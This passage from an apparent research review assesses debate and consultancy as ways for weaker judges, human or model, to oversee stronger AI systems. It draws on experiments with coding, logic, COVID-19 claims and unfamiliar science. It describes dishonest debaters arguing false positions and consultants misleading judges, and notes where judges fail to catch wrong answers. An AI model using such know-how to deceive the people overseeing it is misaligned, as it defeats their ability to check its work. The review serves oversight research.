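A second consultant did not substitute for a critic. In preliminary runs on code, two consultants each defended their own solution without seeing the other's. The score changed by +2.1 points (interval −1.5 to +5.6) for the larger Qwen pair and by −5.6 points for the smaller pair. A second consultant had accounted for most of debate's advantage in the hidden-passage experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, but that consultant always argued for the opposite answer, whereas both consultants in the code runs argued for acceptance.

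### Removing the rebuttals

Cutting every speech after the critic's opening made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings on code and logic. Judges gave the same verdict with and without those speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen pair on code, 36 of 976 verdicts changed, and the error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the rebuttals (rough interval −0.4 to +2.0). For the smaller Qwen pair, the extra speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but accuracy stayed about the same.

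Earlier experiments also found that one round worked as well as several, but their opening rounds contained no replies. Here the critic reads the solution before it speaks, so its opening is already a reply. The result fits the idea that exposing a specific error helps a judge, while the proposer's defense and the exchange that followed added nothing.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a cheaper procedure for labelling solutions, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and a judge decides. On the logic puzzles with Gemini, this cost about $0.13 per problem instead of $0.49. They suggest it only for prompted models.

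### The trouble with F1

Under the June post, a commenter objected that macro-F1 could favor debate even if judges were guessing. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, and F1 penalizes lopsided verdicts. Suppose that 50 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50. One who accepts 90% at random accepts 45 correct solutions, rejects 5 wrong ones and makes 50 errors, so its macro-F1 is ½ · (90/140 + 10/60), or about 0.40. Both judges have an accuracy of 50%, yet one appears ten points better. (The commenter put the lower score at 0.18, which overstates the effect on macro-F1.)

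The group replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code, where the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges accepting solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, compared with the observed difference of 14 points.

The group also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A judge that guesses scores zero on average, however often it says "correct". The published error rates imply that this Qwen judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions in both formats, but 61% of wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. J therefore rose from about 0.34 with consultancy to 0.62 with debate. The group reports that debate's advantage on this measure was significant in all five pairings it counts as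 successes.

The reply answers the objection that the gains come from guessing, but how large they look still depends on the metric. In accuracy, debate's lead over consultancy was 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. For the same Qwen pair in mathematics, a lead of about 16 points in macro-F1 corresponds to only 2.5 points of accuracy (interval 1.0 to 4.1). When most solutions are correct, catching the wrong ones changes few verdicts, so accuracy understates debate's effect and macro-F1 can make a modest change look large.

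### Is a cooperative critic still debate?

The commenter also doubted that the experiment tested debate, and called the setup "a scaffolded grader". In the 2018 proposal, one debater's win is the other's loss, but the prompts for the 2026 coding experiment described a collaborative review in which the proposer and critic could both win. The critic was told to agree with any reasonable solution.

One practical reason to let the critic choose is that prompted models often defend assigned wrong answers badly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who could not program judged arguments about what code would output. The team dropped it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

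But when a critic is free to agree or object, its verdict is itself evidence, and a judge can improve by copying it without following any argument. An opponent that must always object can help only through its arguments, because its objection carries no information. None of the four formats showed the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons, so the arguments' contribution cannot be measured separately. The judges' gains closely matched the critics' leads, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the verdict.

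A critic that is free to agree with the proposer can also miss errors that an opponent would have attacked. The Claude Opus critic accepted about half of the proposer's wrong solutions, and in those cases two models stronger than the judge presented a wrong solution as correct. The critic and proposer were copies of the same model, so they probably tended to miss the same errors. Neither had any reason to deceive the judge, so the gains show that an honest second opinion can help a weaker model catch unintentional mistakes. They provide little evidence about a proposer that is trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

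Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their format is not adversarial and hope to train models under both adversarial and cooperative rules. The cooperative version would reward or penalize the players when they disagree, do neither when they agree on a correct solution, and penalize both when they agree on a wrong one. Without an answer key, only the judge could impose that last penalty, and only by overruling two stronger models.

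## Human judges without a hidden passage, 2025 and 2026

Almost all of debate's weak results on closed tasks come from experiments that used language models as judges. Kenton and colleagues used models as "stand-ins for human judges", and these models sometimes overlooked a refutation that a debater had stated explicitly. People might follow such a refutation better. They also know less than a model about most exam subjects, so they have more to learn from a debate.

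In the earlier experiments with human judges, the judges could read the story or see quotations from it. Michael and colleagues pointed out that they had not tested debate on people with firm views, because their judges began with no strong opinion. Two later studies dropped the hidden story and recorded what judges believed beforehand. In both, judges were more accurate after a debate but not after ordinary consultancy.

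### COVID-19 claims and judges with firm views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had two copies of GPT-4o debate whether 121 claims about COVID-19 were true. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. GPT-4o received reference sources to cite, so the task was not strictly closed, and judges could gain from the cited evidence as well as the arguments.

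The team screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. A judge first called a claim true or false and rated her confidence. She then went through three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, whom she could question, and answered again. The team analyzed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The ten-point gap in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01), though the 896 verdicts came from only 68 people.

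Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised that of skeptical judges from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate therefore finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points ahead among skeptical judges, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

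### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no sources. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from memory, and judges had to rely on its claims for any fact they did not already know.

The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each judge first chose between two general beliefs about a topic, and the team kept roughly equal numbers of judges who chose correctly and incorrectly. The judge then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate about them and chose again. Each person judged only one debate.

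In one pair, the correct statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The incorrect statement is that the country supported exploratory research, then changed course after concluding that such flights were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater argued that a government cannot ban something that does not yet work.

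The team put the dishonest debater at a disadvantage by requiring it to stay consistent with the false general belief, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Many people have heard of Concorde, and without this rule the debater could have admitted that it flew and disputed only the American policy. The rule stopped the two sides from drifting towards the same position, but it may also have made the lies easier to spot. No outside experts verified the statements. The team counted as true the general belief that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

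Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correcting for the number of tests). Nineteen judges corrected a wrong answer, and four changed a right one to a wrong one. The 95% interval for the gain is about 7 to 26 percentage points. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 41.3% starting figure was probably bad luck, since judges in the other conditions got about half of their first answers right. A low start inflates the gain, because a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. If the 23 judges who changed their answers had done so regardless of whether their first answers were right, the group would still have gained about four correct answers. It gained 15, so luck explains only part of the rise.

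Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither gain was significant after correction. Combining all 324 people gives a steadier estimate, with accuracy rising from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points with an interval of roughly 5 to 16. The effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

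The discussions that followed did not significantly improve accuracy. Majority votes by groups of three did better, with 62.5% correct, but the researchers assembled these groups afterwards from individual answers. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, so the votes improved accuracy no more than averaging out separate errors would.

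### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

The team asked another 89 people one question before the debate and a question on a different subtopic after it. For example, a judge who had read the debate about American policy might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge convinced by the debate that supersonic airliners existed should choose the commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics".

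The data do not establish this. The reported p-value of 1.0 is from a test of whether 58.4% differs from chance, not whether accuracy rose. Without the correction for multiple tests it would be about 0.14, but 52 correct answers out of 89 could still easily come from guessing. The rise of 7.9 points has an interval of about −4 to +20. Nobody answered the second question without first reading a debate, so an easier second question could also explain some of the rise.

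The team also argues that judges were about equally accurate whether the final question matched the debate (57.6%) or not (58.4%). But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which is too wide to show that the two are equal. By the same reasoning, consultancy and debate would be equal, because the interval for the nine-point gap between their final accuracies also includes zero (about −6 to +24 points). Transfer is still possible, but a convincing test would need several times as many people.

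### What recording the first answer reveals

Most earlier experiments compared separate conditions, such as debate and an unaided baseline, without asking for an answer before the debate. If one group happens to start with fewer right answers, researchers can't see this and may attribute the difference to the protocol. In the October 2026 experiment, debate leads consultancy by nine points on final answers but by 19 points (interval about 2 to 36) on the change from initial answers. In the COVID-19 study, where the groups started almost level, the two figures are ten and eight points.

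A first answer also makes it possible to count separately the errors a protocol corrects and the errors it causes. The last two columns are shares of all sessions.

| Study | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% |
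| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

In both studies, debate corrected about as many wrong answers as consultancy did. Almost all of its advantage came from judges abandoning fewer right answers, which a comparison of final accuracies alone would not have shown. This suggests that an opponent helped mainly by stopping a mistaken adviser from talking judges out of correct answers.

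In the October 2026 study, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they became no more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. A developer who treated confidence as a sign of accuracy would therefore have been misled more by the consultancies than by the debates.

Before-and-after figures cannot show what caused a change. People may improve because they think about a question twice, or they may keep an answer because they have already committed to it. A short encyclopedia entry on Concorde might have taught judges as much as the debate did. To rule out such explanations, experimenters need to randomly assign other people to a suitable alternative and compare the changes. Neither study had a group that answered twice with either nothing or a neutral text in between. The consultancy groups partly fill this gap, since their flat results suggest that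 a second look alone does not raise accuracy. But their advisers were wrong about half the time, which could have cancelled out any benefit from reconsidering.

### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their debates, collecting about 200 verdicts per model in the simplest version. In another version, a system prompt told half the judges to hold the true general belief about the topic and the other half the false one.

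| Judge | Own beliefs, before → after | p | Assigned beliefs, before → after | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | .044 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | .16 | 52.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 1.0 | 50.3% → 60.1% | < .001 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 1.0 | 53.8% → 60.9% | .022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | .068 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 1.0 |

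The contrast between people who correct themselves and models that do not is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Models that answered from their own beliefs already had most answers right, so they had little room to improve. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which lost six points, finished about 20 points ahead of the human judges.

Assigning beliefs to the five models lowered their starting accuracy to about the human level. Two then gained seven and ten points, both within the interval for the human gain. The other three hardly changed, but a model told to play a skeptic differs from a person who doesn't know the answer. The prompt asked judges to respond from their assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The team acknowledges that a judge that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

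The results for three small open models are better evidence that some judges cannot use a debate. All three were less accurate after the debates when they answered from their own beliefs, but only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. It could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debates must have led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Human judges had no clear advantage in the COVID-19 study either. Rahman and colleagues report that, after debates, language model judges were 69.8% accurate and human judges were 70.1% accurate. Model judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

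The use of models as judges therefore cannot alone explain the closed-task results of 2024. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why it helped people on unfamiliar science but mostly did not help well-informed models. However, both human studies dealt with factual claims, and neither included problems like the logic puzzles on which model judges had missed a valid refutation, so they do not show whether people would have noticed it.

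### An adviser that chooses its own answer

A consultant who is wrong half the time does far more damage than most real advisers would. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that people using an AI system often have to decide whether to accept a single model's answer. This resembles consultancy, except that the model has normally chosen the answer itself.

The COVID-19 data give an idea of how much this matters. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser picked its own answers and were right with probability q, judges who reacted in the same way would have an accuracy of

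0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

This exceeds the 70% they achieved with debate once q is above about 0.7. GPT-4o with access to scientific sources could plausibly do better than that. The estimate is rough, because people may also be easiest to mislead on the claims that GPT-4o gets wrong.

Debate looks worse in this comparison on the science questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which the team counted as weaker than the debater, answered 93% of them correctly unaided. A person who accepted all its answers would have done far better than the people who read the debates.

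Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against this harder baseline in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version, calls these arguments "one-turn debates".

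The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who chatted with it but had not seen the opposing arguments answered 69% correctly, significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003). Those who had seen the arguments answered 73% correctly, which did not differ significantly from the model's score. When the model was wrong, people who had seen the arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < .001), with no matching loss when it was right. This is promising for debate, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

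A second experiment replaced the arguments with written research guidance. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer that GPT-4 had chosen and defended, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received questions that the model suggested they look into. Freelancers with these suggestions were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without them and 73% for ten people who had no AI help.

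Online research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. They call this confirmation bias and worry it could affect any form of oversight in which judges know or can guess the model's own answer. A debate would not automatically avoid the problem if the judge could tell which side the stronger model favored.

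In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Neither the COVID-19 study nor the October 2026 study provided such a test, because both assigned the consultant's answer instead of letting the consultant choose it. The confirmation-bias experiments included only single arguments for each side, so they provide little evidence about longer debates. Recchia later co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

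Some researchers doubt that open consultancy is the right target. The commenter who doubted that the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate granted that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways, but argued that scalable oversight has to be tested in an adversarial setting. Reporting results separately for questions on which the adviser is wrong would partly address both concerns, but it makes experiments with people expensive. Researchers would need about 170 verdicts on such questions per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 55% in the share of errors that judges catch. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, they would need about 1,700 verdicts per protocol, unless they deliberately select questions that it gets wrong.
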